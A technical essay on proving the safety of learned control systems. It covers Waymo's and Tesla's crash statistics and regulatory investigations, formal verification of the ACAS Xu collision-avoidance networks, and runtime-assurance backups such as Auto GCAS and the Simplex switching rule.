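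The choice of streets has a larger effect. Waymo's injury-crash rate is similar in Phoenix and San Francisco, at 0.56 and 0.67 per million miles, but the human benchmark is 1.95 in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo adjusts the benchmarks to reflect the parts of each city where its taxis drive most. The 90% reduction in San Francisco therefore depends on an estimate of how dangerous those streets are for human drivers. IIHS found only a 35% reduction there, although it also counted crashes without injuries and covered an earlier period.

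Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports another objection from some critics, who argue that comparing expensive new vehicles with an average fleet, which includes old cars and distracted drivers, mostly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. This is a good objection to the claim that the software drives better than an attentive person in a modern car. It matters less to a city deciding whether such taxis would reduce injuries on its streets, since they would replace average driving.

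The rules for counting crashes can also hide harm. Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police records do not count untouched vehicles. If a Waymo taxi stops abruptly and two other cars collide behind it, the comparison omits the crash. When Waymo cannot get a police report in time, it classes the severity of a possibly serious crash as unknown. Serious crashes are so few that three more would cut the reduction from 95% to 90%. According to Infobae, Phil Koopman, a vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks aggregate dashboards can serve as public relations and play down unusual failures and minor incidents.

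### What the mileage does not cover

The 3/*n* bound applies to one unchanging driver, but Waymo keeps updating its software. If it released a new version every six weeks, each version would drive about 24 million miles at Waymo's reported pace of over 4 million miles a week. With no deaths in those miles, the upper bound on the version's death rate would be 12.5 per 100 million miles, more than eleven times the human rate. Waymo describes its crash statistics as a retrospective check and uses a separate safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough, to decide whether a version is ready.

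New cities pose a similar problem. The hub lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes for Atlanta because there were none in 8.6 million miles. But a driver as dangerous as the human benchmark would have no serious crashes over that distance about 15% of the time. The 95% upper limit on the cars' rate is 0.35 serious crashes per million miles, which is worse than the human rate of 0.22. There is strong evidence of a lower rate in Los Angeles, where Waymo's cars have driven 67 million miles without a serious crash and the limit is 0.045, against a human rate of 0.15. The cars drive only on urban roads that have been mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026), so none of their miles support a claim about unmapped roads.

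Even in a familiar city, miles are not independent of one another, because the cars run the same software and can meet the same weather at the same time. Suppose that one mile in 10,000 is in thick fog and that the policy fails once in every 10,000 miles of fog. Averaged over all driving, it fails only once in 100 million miles. But if thick fog covered the whole fleet for a week in which it drove 4 million miles, there would be about 400 failures.

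Some harms may not appear in the driving record until they happen on a large scale. A faulty update could disable the brakes of thousands of cars on the same morning. Years of safe driving are weak evidence against such an event because they include few occasions when it could have happened.

### Getting more from fewer miles

Simulation is the most direct of several ways to reduce the mileage developers need. In the fog example, 30,000 failure-free miles of simulated fog would support the same limit as 300 million miles of ordinary driving. That limit applies to real roads only if the simulated fog affects the sensors as real fog does and fog makes up one mile in 10,000. Simulation also covers only conditions that someone thought to include.

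Developers can also count milder events, such as airbag deployments, and infer the rate of deaths from them. This works if the ratio of mild to severe crashes is the same for the machine as for people, but Waymo's data suggest that it differs. Front-to-rear collisions make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes but about a sixth of those in the human benchmark, and serious crashes make up 1.6% of its injury crashes, compared with almost 6% in the benchmark. The difference favours Waymo, but it also shows that human proportions are a poor guide to the machine's. A different system could have fewer minor crashes and more deadly ones.

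A Bayesian analysis starts from earlier evidence about the failure rate and updates it with new miles. In a simple version, the earlier evidence counts as *b* failure-free miles, and the upper limit on the failure rate after *n* more failure-free miles is 3/(*b* + *n*). Someone who accepts that earlier software versions and simulations count as 200 million failure-free miles would need only another 75 million to reach RAND's threshold. People can then debate the value of *b* openly. Waymo's injury rates have stayed stable through years of updates, which is a reason to give old miles considerable weight for common kinds of crash, but those miles provide no evidence about a fault introduced by the latest update.

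### Tesla's network and its human backup

In its release notes for version 12 of FSD (2024), Tesla announced a single end-to-end neural network for driving on city streets, trained on millions of video clips and replacing more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code. The company later extended the approach to highways. "End-to-end" means that training adjusts the whole path from camera images to driving commands together. Other systems can still run alongside the network. For example, when Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021 and rely on cameras alone, it added a system meant to detect when the cameras' view has degraded and warn the driver.

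In Tesla's driver-assistance system, the driver is the backup controller. Fox 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system* reports Tesla's position that drivers must pay attention and intervene when necessary. This protects people only if the driver notices the problem in time. At 60 miles per hour, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels 40 metres before braking.

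People are also bad at supervising a machine that rarely fails. IIHS warns that monotonous supervision tires drivers and that many trust such systems too much. Soha's *Hàng loạt tài xế Tesla ngủ gật* describes an NBC News investigation that found dozens of videos of people apparently asleep in moving Teslas. Some owners blocked the driver-monitoring camera with a folded banknote.

A crash rate under supervision also reflects both the network and the driver. If drivers catch 99 of every 100 dangerous errors, the network alone would crash a hundred times as often as recorded. In a June 2026 letter to the regulator, Senator Markey's office (2026) cited a Reuters investigation and accused Tesla of using misleading and incomplete statistics to claim that FSD is far safer than human driving. Outsiders cannot easily check such claims, because US rules require companies to report crashes but not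 miles.

### The investigation of crashes in poor visibility

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, began investigating crashes involving Tesla's FSD in glare, fog and dust in October 2024, after four reported crashes. On 18 March 2026 it upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, a stage that typically precedes a recall, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. The document opening the analysis, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), covers about 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal, with six more under review.

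In the crashes NHTSA examined, the system either did not detect that common conditions had impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before impact. NHTSA found further crashes in Tesla's responses, in which FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla began to develop an update to the warning system in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. Tesla's own analysis was that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA believes that limitations in Tesla's data could have led to under-reporting.

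Nobody outside Tesla can calculate a failure rate from the nine crashes, because nobody outside Tesla knows how many miles its cars drove in such conditions. But the crashes point to a possible common-cause failure, in which one fault defeats two components meant to protect against each other's failures. If glare hides the vehicle ahead from the driving network and the warning system does not recognise the glare, the driver gets no warning.

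On 2 July, NHTSA sent Tesla *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), which says that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD could no longer handle the conditions or that they had to intervene. The agency asked how long the system takes to recognise poor visibility and alert the driver. It also requested monthly mileage for each driving mode, which is needed to calculate a failure rate per mile and was missing. Another request covered everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". Its contents are not public, and Playtech's *Tesla, pusă sub presiune de propriul document „Radar Saves Us”* points out that the title alone does not show that Tesla considered removing radar a mistake. Playtech adds that NHTSA wants Tesla to justify changing a degradation warning from red to yellow and removing its sound. Tesla had until 12 August to reply.

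Other inquiries concern how FSD drives when its view is clear. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) opened an investigation of about 2.9 million vehicles for offences including running red lights. In October 2026 the agency began to evaluate a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in school zones (NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026)). In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported further deaths in federal records, which are redacted in ways that make it hard to learn what happened. A report that a system was engaged does not establish that it caused the crash.

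Tesla has begun to remove the human backup. On 3 September 2026 it started a commercial service in Austin with a small number of Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or brake pedal. The same day, NHTSA opened an audit into how Tesla had certified them (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). By mid-November the regulator's data contained eight Cybercab crashes (Soha, *Taxi tự lái Cybercab của Tesla đâm va 8 lần*, 2026). Four involved driverless cars moving at under 5 miles per hour, with no injuries. The others involved test cars with steering wheels and supervising drivers, one of them travelling at 53 miles per hour. Without the mileage, these counts are little evidence of whether a Cybercab is safer than a Waymo taxi.

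### The case for end-to-end driving

In a conventional stack, perception software summarises the scene for the planner, perhaps as a list of objects with their positions, speeds and types. The planner receives nothing that the summary omits. In a 2025 post defending Tesla's approach, Ashok Elluswamy, who leads the company's AI software, gave the example of a car that should wait for chickens crossing a road but drive around geese that have settled on it. An engineer would have to anticipate that difference and design a way for the perception software to pass it to the planner. An end-to-end network can use anything in the images that helps it drive, and training improves its perception where mistakes would affect the driving most.

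Elluswamy also argued that human judgement is hard to write as rules. If a large puddle covers the lane and the opposite lane is clear, a sensible driver may briefly cross the centre line. A rule against crossing it would wrongly prevent this, and each exception engineers add can conflict with another rule. A network can learn this trade-off from many examples of people making it.

The moral argument for self-driving cars is that human drivers kill people every day, so a policy that halves deaths on average is worth having even if nobody can prove a limit on its worst error. In RAND's *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves compared allowing automated cars on the road once they are slightly safer than human drivers against waiting until they are nearly perfect. Waiting led to more deaths in most of the futures they modelled.

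Waymo's record supports the claim that automated cars can reduce average harm. It does not show that an end-to-end network can do so alone, because Waymo's cars also use lidar and radar and run onboard checks on the planned path. Tesla has published no driverless record of similar size. The moral argument for FSD still lacks its main premise, a measured rate of harm without a human ready to intervene.

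The argument about lost information is strongest against layers between the cameras and the learned planner. A separate check can leave the network's camera input intact, use its own sensors to estimate distances and reject only dangerous plans. But its designers would still face the problem of brittle rules, since a check that never let the car cross the centre line would leave it waiting in front of the puddle.

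## ACAS Xu and proofs about the neural network itself

Counting miles tests a learned policy without examining its parameters. If a network is small and its inputs have a clear physical meaning, engineers can use its parameters to prove what it will output for every input in a given range. The best-known example is a set of 45 experimental networks for ACAS Xu (Airborne Collision Avoidance System X, with "u" for unmanned), a system that tells an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft.

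### From a lookup table to 45 networks

ACAS Xu began as a table of scores, not a neural network. Its designers modelled an encounter between two aircraft as a series of decisions with uncertain outcomes, then used an optimisation method called dynamic programming to score every possible advisory in millions of situations. The table took up hundreds of gigabytes. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) explain that removing entries where the scores vary smoothly shrank it to just over 2 gigabytes, still too much for certified aircraft computers. Modern hardware could hold it, but certifying new hardware is slow and expensive. Julian and his colleagues estimated that anything under 120 megabytes would fit on existing equipment.

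Seven numbers describe each situation: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the direction to it, its relative heading, the two speeds, the time until the aircraft are no longer separated vertically, and the previous advisory. The possible advisories are "clear of conflict" and a left or right turn, either weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second).

Julian and colleagues trained a 2.4-megabyte network to reproduce the table. The best and second-best scores are often close, so a small error can change the advisory. With ordinary training, the network matched the table's turning advisories only 72–74% of the time. Penalising errors more heavily when they could change the ranking raised this to 90–94%. In millions of simulated encounters, the network outperformed the table on most measures of safety and efficiency, apparently because it smoothed out the table's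 coarse steps.

To speed up the calculation, the developers replaced the single network with 45 smaller ones, one for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time to loss of vertical separation. Each network takes the other five numbers as inputs and outputs a score for each of the five advisories, and the system issues the one with the lowest score. Each network has 300 hidden units in six layers and about 13,000 parameters.

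### How Reluplex proves a property

Earlier collision avoidance systems went through 1.5 million simulated encounters as part of certification. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argue that such testing cannot rule out faulty behaviour between the tested points, and they present a program that can.

Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum *z* of the values in the previous layer and applies a function called ReLU. If *z* is positive, the unit is "on" and outputs *z*; otherwise it is "off" and outputs zero. If every unit were fixed as on or off, the network would reduce to linear equations and inequalities, and a standard algorithm, the simplex method, could determine whether any input in the range violates the property. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations of on and off.

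A network with two hidden units shows how the cases work. Suppose it receives a delivery robot's sideways offset *x*, in metres, and outputs a speed reduction

*y* = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*).

An engineer wants to prove that *y* never exceeds 1 when *x* is between −1 and 1. The solver looks for a violation, an *x* in that range with *y* > 1:

- First unit on, second off: *y* = *x*, which is at most 1.
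- First off, second on: *y* = −*x*, which is also at most 1.
- Both on or both off: *x* must be 0, so *y* = 0.

Every case contradicts *y* > 1, so no violation exists and the property holds for all the infinitely many values of *x*.

Reluplex splits into cases only when it has to. It starts with values that may violate some of the constraints and fixes the violations one at a time. Katz and colleagues illustrate this by asking whether an input *x* between 0 and 1 can produce an output of at least 0.5. Reluplex starts with every value at zero and raises the output to 0.5. This requires the first unit to output 0.5, so its weighted sum and *x* must also be 0.5. The second unit's weighted sum is then −0.5 and its output is 0. All the constraints now hold, so *x* = 0.5 is a solution, and Reluplex did not need to split into cases to find it.

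If the same unit needs repair five times, Reluplex splits on it. After each split, it recalculates the range of values each unit can take, which often fixes other units as on or off. In the ACAS Xu networks, splitting on about 10% of the units was often enough to fix all the others. But Katz and colleagues prove that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids a very long search in the worst case.

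### The ten properties

| Required behaviour | Networks tested | Result | Time for completed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Intruder distant and much slower: the "clear of conflict" score stays below a fixed limit | 45 | Proved for 41; 4 timed out | 110 hours |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | Proved for 1; violated in 35 | 23 hours |
| 3. Intruder directly ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all | 7.8 hours |
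| 4. Intruder directly ahead, moving away but slower: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all | 3.5 hours |
| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: strong right turn | 1 | Proved | 5.4 hours |
| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 50 hours |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after a weak left turn: "clear of conflict" or another weak left | 1 | Violated | 11 hours |
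| 9. Intruder near after a weak right turn: strong left turn | 1 | Proved | 28 hours |
| 10. Intruder far away after a strong left turn: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 5.5 hours |

Reluplex proved that the property held in 130 of the 171 combinations of property and network, found violations in 36 and ran out of time on five. The completed runs took about ten days of computing.

Katz and colleagues judged the 35 failures of property 2 acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory. The specification was therefore wrong, or at least stricter than the designers needed. The failure of property 8, however, was a real defect. Reluplex found an input for which the network's output differed from the lookup table's, confirming a discrepancy that had also appeared in simulation, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

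Katz and colleagues also tested whether small changes to the inputs could alter the advisory. At one of five test points, changing each scaled input by up to 0.025 never altered it, but a change of 0.05 could. The time needed grew steeply with the size of the change. At another point, the proof took 6 seconds for changes of up to 0.01 and four hours for changes of up to 0.1.

### Faster proofs from bounds

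Newer tools begin with interval propagation, which takes less computation. It computes a lower and an upper bound on each unit's value, one layer at a time. In the two-unit example, *x* lies between −1 and 1, so each unit's output lies between 0 and 1 and their sum between 0 and 2. These bounds are correct but too loose to prove that *y* is at most 1, because the calculation ignores that both units depend on the same *x* and cannot both output 1. In a deep network, the bounds get looser with each layer.

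Linear bound propagation keeps track of that dependence by enclosing each ReLU between straight lines. If *z* lies between −1 and 1, then ReLU(*z*) is at most (*z* + 1)/2. Applying this to both units gives

*y* ≤ (*x* + 1)/2 + (−*x* + 1)/2 = 1,

which proves the property without any cases. For larger networks the lines usually leave a gap between the bound and the true maximum. The tool then divides the problem and computes new bounds for each part, a procedure called branch and bound. In the example, even plain intervals succeed after one division, since for *x* between 0 and 1 the second unit is off, and for *x* between −1 and 0 the first is off. Graphics processors can compute bounds for many such parts at once.

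Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the best tools have converged on this combination. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 2,575 questions in the main track, with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples. It won again in 2026. The competition still uses the ACAS Xu properties, as a set of 186 questions, and now allows 116 seconds per question.

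### What the tools can handle

The benchmarks in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) roughly indicate the current range, though tools do not necessarily solve every question in a benchmark.

| Network | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller for a simulated quadrotor | 275 | 6 | The controller is stable within a region |
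| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | The right advisory in a given situation |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | Same label after small changes to every pixel |
| Camera-based aircraft taxiing | 203,000 | 4 | The output stays close to a simple linear formula |
| Image classifier with 200 classes | 3.6 million | 9,408 | Same label after small changes to every pixel |
| Estimator of the distance to a vehicle ahead, joined to an image generator | 0.5–68 million | 5 | The estimated distance is nearly right |
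| VGGNet-16, an older image classifier | 138 million | Up to 150,528 | Same label after changes to one pixel, several or all |

Parameter count alone is a poor measure of how hard a network is to verify. If only one pixel of an image can vary, most units in a very large network may each stay on or stay off for every allowed input. A much smaller network can be harder to verify if many inputs vary or if it contains operations more complicated than ReLU. The two vision transformers in the table have only two or three layers because their designers shrank them to make verification feasible. They classify about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

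Networks can be trained to make proofs easier, though this usually lowers their accuracy. Ladner and colleagues report on a classifier trained this way to sort photographs only 32 pixels wide into ten classes. It labelled 83.5% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that 66.0% would keep the correct label if every pixel changed by up to 2/255 of the brightness range. For changes of up to 8/255, about 3% of the range, the corresponding figures for a separately trained network were 57.2% and 35.5%. These results are useful for comparing training methods, but a braking system with proofs for only a third of its test images would still need another safety argument.

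### When rounding breaks a proof

Most verifiers treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but the computer that runs the network rounds. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, because the computer cannot store 100,000,001 at that precision. Subtracting 100 million from itself first and then adding 1 gives 1. A network adds thousands of numbers, and different processors may add them in a different order, so their results can differ.

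Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that rounding errors can make verification results wrong in practice. They found inputs to a trained network that contradicted the robustness claims of a supposedly exact verifier. They also constructed networks that made another type of verifier return wrong results. They concluded that a verifier must model rounding accurately or allow for its worst effect. Reluplex limits its rounding errors by checking them regularly, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee correct results.

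In the 2025 competition, some counterexamples violated a property on one machine but not on another. When the organisers accepted counterexamples that missed a violation by up to one in a million, the number of answers they counted as wrong rose from 5 to 17 for NeuralSAT, which placed second, and from 2 to 20 for CORA, which placed fourth. Most of these are borderline cases, which an engineer could guard against by requiring a safety margin larger than any possible rounding error. For ACAS Xu, this would mean proving that the right advisory scores better than the others by at least that margin.

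Verifiers can also contain ordinary bugs. The developers of vibecheck, the runner-up in 2026, built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. Competitions catch some errors by including questions with known answers. A stronger remedy, which Kaulen and colleagues name as a longer-term goal, is to require each tool to output a proof that a separate program can check. Users would then no longer have to trust the verifier itself.

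### Why a proof about the network is not a proof about the flight

Property 3 concerns head-on encounters, but it does not guarantee that the aircraft will avoid a collision. It covers intruders 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, with the two aircraft flying at no less than 980 and 960 feet per second. They are approaching each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so if they are at the same height they will meet in less than a second. A strong turn in that time would move the aircraft only about 7 metres sideways. The network gives the required output throughout this region, but the output may come too late to prevent a collision. The property also does not specify which way to turn.

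The whole system can also lack a property that was proved for the network. Because sensors are imperfect, ACAS Xu as Julian and colleagues describe it scores several possible situations and averages the scores, weighted by how likely each situation is. Suppose two situations are equally likely, and the scores for left, "clear of conflict" and right are 0, 1 and 10 in the first and 10, 1 and 0 in the second. A turn has the lowest score in both situations, as property 3 requires. But the averages are 5, 1 and 5, so the system would output "clear of conflict".

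A proof about the flight has to cover the closed loop of network, aircraft and intruder over the whole encounter. One method starts with a set of possible states, computes every advisory the network could give in those states, computes the states each advisory could lead to one second later, and repeats. The computed sets usually include states the aircraft cannot reach, and this excess can grow at every step until the sets are too large to be useful for a proof.

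In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) started from unsafe states and searched backwards for earlier states from which the networks' advisories would lead to them. They rounded the state to a grid to keep the search manageable, and they found unsafe encounters.

One encounter in the paper begins with a faster intruder almost directly behind the aircraft. Over eleven seconds, the distance between them falls from about 4,200 to 1,800 feet while the advisory changes from a weak right turn to a strong one. The calculation assumes that the aircraft obeys each advisory at once and the intruder flies straight, so neither a slow response nor an unpredictable intruder explains the drop in distance. Four different networks produce the advisories in that time, with the system switching between them as the vertical separation shrinks and the previous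 advisory changes. None of the ten properties covers what happens across such a switch.

This result is compatible with the good average performance in simulation. It does not establish how often such encounters would occur in real traffic, or that the original table would have handled them better, but it shows that even a long list of proved properties may omit the most important one. Katz and colleagues had suggested combining their method with an analysis of whether following the advisories avoids collisions.

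### Specifications over pixels

The ACAS Xu properties are easy to write because the inputs are physical quantities. In property 5, "near and approaching from the left" means a distance of 250 to 400 feet and a direction of 0.2 to 0.4 radians to the left, with heading and speed also limited to set ranges. The ranges may be wrong, but anyone can read and criticise them.

There is no known way to state "yield to the pedestrian" as a condition on a camera's pixels. A 1,920 by 1,080 colour image consists of about 6.2 million numbers, and nobody can write down which combinations show a pedestrian about to cross. Another trained network could classify the images, but the specification would then include that network's errors.

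Most proofs about images therefore use a substitute called local robustness. The engineer takes one photograph with a known label and proves that no small change to its pixels alters the network's answer. The proof does not cover a photograph of the same pedestrian one step to the left, because moving a dark coat against a bright wall changes many pixels by a large amount. Robustness to physical changes can also be hard to prove, even when the changes are simple to describe. One benchmark in the 2026 competition covers real movements of a camera inside a room, but they are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre.

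A more promising approach is to verify the network together with an image generator. In the distance-estimation benchmark, a trained generator produces a camera image from the true distance to a vehicle and four numbers that control the surroundings. A second network estimates the distance from that image. The tool treats the two as a single network, so an engineer can again write the property over five numbers. Whenever the true distance lies in a given range, the estimate must lie in a slightly wider one. The aircraft taxiing benchmark does the same with the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two numbers for the environment.

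The proof then covers only images that the generator can produce. If the generator cannot produce images with snow or a low sun, the guarantee does not cover those conditions. The images in the distance benchmark are also at most 64 pixels wide. Still, this approach makes the assumption explicit, and engineers can test it by comparing generated images with real ones.

### The distance to large driving models

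Large learned driving models can have billions of parameters. A model with 5 billion would be about 375,000 times the size of a single ACAS Xu network and 36 times the size of VGGNet-16, the largest network in the competition. It would also process several camera images at once and use transformer operations that verifiers can currently handle only in small networks. Faster tools will narrow this gap, but someone would still have to write the missing specification.

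Some current proposals give a weaker guarantee but work for larger networks. For example, two of the 2026 tools, NNV and n2v, can sample a network's behaviour and calculate a statistical bound.

Other researchers keep the full proof but apply it to small networks that control a machine from a few measured quantities. They train a second network alongside the controller as a certificate, a function of the state that must satisfy a simple condition at every step. To prove stability, the certificate's value must fall at each step until the machine settles. To prove safety, the certificate must define an invariant set, like the one in the braking example, that the machine's state never leaves. A verifier checks only one step from every state, and the result holds for any number of steps, which avoids the growing sets of the forward method.

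So far, the safety certificates in the competition cover control tasks with two to six state variables. The stability benchmark uses a quadrotor that moves in two dimensions, and it models the quadrotor's motion with a trained network that only approximates the physics. Such a certificate could not directly cover a camera-driven car, but it could cover a small backup controller that overrides the car's large model at runtime.

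## Auto GCAS and the verified backup that takes over

The best-known system for overriding an unverified controller is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which protects human pilots. In May 2016 a student was flying an F-16 over Arizona at more than 400 knots when a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity made him pass out. The turn became a dive, and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, flying nearby, radioed him three times to recover. At about the time of the third call, Auto GCAS rolled the aircraft level and pulled it out of the dive, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Hobbs and colleagues, who describe the incident, write that F-16s received the system in autumn 2014.

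Auto GCAS repeatedly calculates the path the aircraft would take if a recovery began now, and compares that path with a digital map of the terrain plus a safety buffer. While the path clears the buffer, the pilot has full control. When it no longer does, the system takes over and performs its only manoeuvre, a roll to wings level followed by a pull-up at 5 g. It returns control as soon as the aircraft will clear the terrain.

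The calculation doesn't depend on who or what is flying. Auto GCAS works even though nobody can prove how a pilot will behave in a nine-g turn, so the same arrangement can also protect an aircraft flown by a neural network.

### Why the system waits

The developers ranked doing no harm first, not interfering second, and preventing collisions third. Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge that this order looks odd for a collision avoidance system but report that it was critical to the system's acceptance. The system can't protect pilots who switch it off, and one pilot said during a study of its development that a single false fly-up, a recovery with no collision imminent, would probably lead pilots to do that.

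In 1995, researchers studied how late an automatic recovery must start to avoid bothering pilots. Pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles, started the recovery when the ground felt too close, then rated the timing and their own anxiety. The researchers measured "time available", the time left until a recovery would just scrape the ground. They concluded that a recovery starting with less than 1.5 seconds available would not bother an alert pilot, who would already have acted. The Arizona aircraft was falling at over 900 feet per second on average, so it would have lost at least 1,350 feet in 1.5 seconds.

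The first two requirements also limit the protection. The automatic recovery must not start during landing or aerial refuelling, at very low speed, or when the nose points too far above the direction of flight. The pilot can interrupt a recovery, turn the system off, or choose a mode with smaller buffers for low flying. The prediction covers only the terrain on the map, and avoiding other aircraft requires a separate system.

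Hobbs and colleagues cite a reliability of 98% for Auto GCAS and report that knowing this figure increased test pilots' trust. Suppose the figure means that the system prevents 98 of every 100 crashes that would otherwise happen. A pilot who would hit the ground once in 100,000 flight hours would then do so once in 5 million. But a learned policy that headed for the ground every 10 hours would still crash every 500 hours. Hobbs and colleagues warn that runtime assurance doesn't remove the need for some confidence in the main controller.

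### The switching rule and its proof

Auto GCAS is an example of the Simplex architecture, which Sha and colleagues developed so that engineers could safely test complex new controllers on critical systems. At each step, a decision module gives control of the machine to either the untrusted controller, here the pilot, or the backup.

The decision module needs a recoverable set *R*, which is an invariant set for the backup controller. Every state in *R* must be safe, and if the backup acts from any state in *R*, the next state must also be in *R*.

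Let *x* be the current state, *u* the command that the untrusted controller proposes, and *F*(*x*, *u*) the state that would follow one step later. The switching rule is then:

If *F*(*x*, *u*) is in *R*, carry out *u*. Otherwise, carry out the backup's command.

We can prove by induction that this preserves safety. Suppose the machine starts in *R* and is still in *R* at some later step. If the module accepts *u*, the next state is in *R* because the module has checked that it is. If the module rejects *u*, the next state is in *R* because of the second property. The machine therefore stays in *R* at every step, and since *R* contains no unsafe state, the machine never reaches one.

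The proof makes no assumption about how the untrusted controller chose *u*, so engineers can replace or retrain a policy without repeating the proof. A statistical bound from miles driven, by contrast, applies only to the version of the policy that drove them. The proof does assume that *F* is accurate, the estimate of *x* is correct, the system starts inside *R*, and the computer finishes its work on time.

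For a simple machine, engineers can work out in advance a formula for checking whether a state is in *R*, such as the braking inequality *v*² ≤ 2*ad*. For a complicated one, the module can simulate the backup from that state and check that the path stays safe and ends somewhere the machine can remain, such as at rest or in a loiter circle. Auto GCAS uses this kind of prediction. Prediction works better in changing surroundings than a set calculated in advance, but Hobbs and colleagues note that noise can make it less accurate as the simulated path gets longer.

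### A robot that needs 1.2 metres

Suppose a delivery robot is moving towards a person at 2 metres per second. It can brake at 2 metres per second squared, and its brakes start to act 0.1 seconds after the command. It travels 0.2 metres during the delay and 1 metre while braking, so it needs 1.2 metres to stop. The decision module runs ten times a second, and the policy's output is to continue at the same speed, which would move the robot another 0.2 metres per step.

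| Gap now | Gap after one more step of the policy | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1.62 m | 1.42 m | The policy continues |
| 1.42 m | 1.22 m | The policy continues |
| 1.22 m | 1.02 m | The backup brakes |

The robot stops 2 centimetres from the person. If the module had compared 1.2 metres with the current gap instead of the next one, it would have let the policy continue at a gap of 1.22 metres and switched to the backup only at 1.02. The robot would have hit the person at about 0.85 metres per second.

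The module must also predict the robot's speed. At 1.8 metres per second, the robot needs 0.99 metres to stop. But if the policy's command would speed the robot up to 2 metres per second during the next step, it would travel 0.19 metres in that step and then need 1.2 metres to stop, so the module should block the command unless the gap is at least 1.39 metres.

The induction covers the delay only if the state includes whether a brake command has already been sent. A robot moving at full speed 1.02 metres from a person is safe if its brakes are about to engage, but will hit the person if no brake command has been sent.

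### A common rule that hands over too late

Many designs use a rule that sounds similar but simulates the untrusted policy instead of the backup. The policy keeps control if its predicted path stays safe for a fixed time. Otherwise, the backup takes over.

Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023), in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, show with a counterexample that this rule is unsafe. In their three-state system, the backup can keep the system safe for ever from the initial state. The policy would move it to a middle state, which is safe, but from which either controller leads to the unsafe state. A module that checks one step ahead allows this move because the middle state is safe, and the backup can then no longer keep the system out of the unsafe state.

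The delivery robot can fail in the same way. With a lookahead of half a second, the module lets the policy continue until the gap falls below 1 metre, but the robot needs 1.2 metres to stop.

Looking a full second ahead would solve the problem for this robot. But Miller and colleagues point out that no lookahead is long enough for every system, because the path from the middle state to the unsafe one can always be longer. An aircraft could face this in a narrow valley that ends in a cliff. If the valley takes 40 seconds to fly through and the aircraft can neither turn around nor climb out, a system that looks 30 seconds ahead will let it enter.

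The fix is to check whether the machine would still be in the recoverable set after the policy's next command, meaning that the backup could still save it. Auto GCAS follows this principle by predicting the recovery rather than the pilot's intended path.

The repaired rule can be too cautious. In another of Miller and colleagues' examples, the rule always blocks the policy because the backup would fail from the middle state, even though the policy itself would always return safely to the start. Similarly, a robot's policy might steer around pedestrians while its backup can only brake in a straight line. The robot would have to approach each pedestrian slowly enough to stop, even when it had plenty of room to pass. A more capable backup reduces this problem. For example, the Automatic Air Collision Avoidance System, which keeps fighter aircraft apart, considers nine manoeuvres.

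Miller and colleagues trained a neural network to do the switching, rewarding it for using the experimental controller and heavily penalising violations. In simulated cruise control, the network let the experimental controller run 54% to 72% of the time, compared with 12% to 19% for a module that calculated every state the system might reach. They prove that an optimal switching policy under these rewards is safe if a safe one exists, but ordinary training does not guarantee an optimal policy, so a learned switch brings back the problem Simplex was meant to solve. The evidence that the trained networks are safe is that they had no violations in 100 randomised simulations of each scenario, which shows only that the failure rate is below about 3% at 95% confidence.

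The same experiments suggest that a correct theory can still be implemented incorrectly. The two conventional modules used for comparison broke the distance limit in three of their six cruise-control runs. Miller and colleagues attribute such violations to the flawed lookahead rule, but this explanation does not fit these runs because they also write that they used the recoverable set for cruise control.

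### Handing control back and retraining the policy

In the original Simplex design, the untrusted controller stayed disabled after the backup took over until someone re-enabled it. That is acceptable when an engineer is testing a new controller, but a delivery robot that stopped after each mistake would constantly need someone to restart it.

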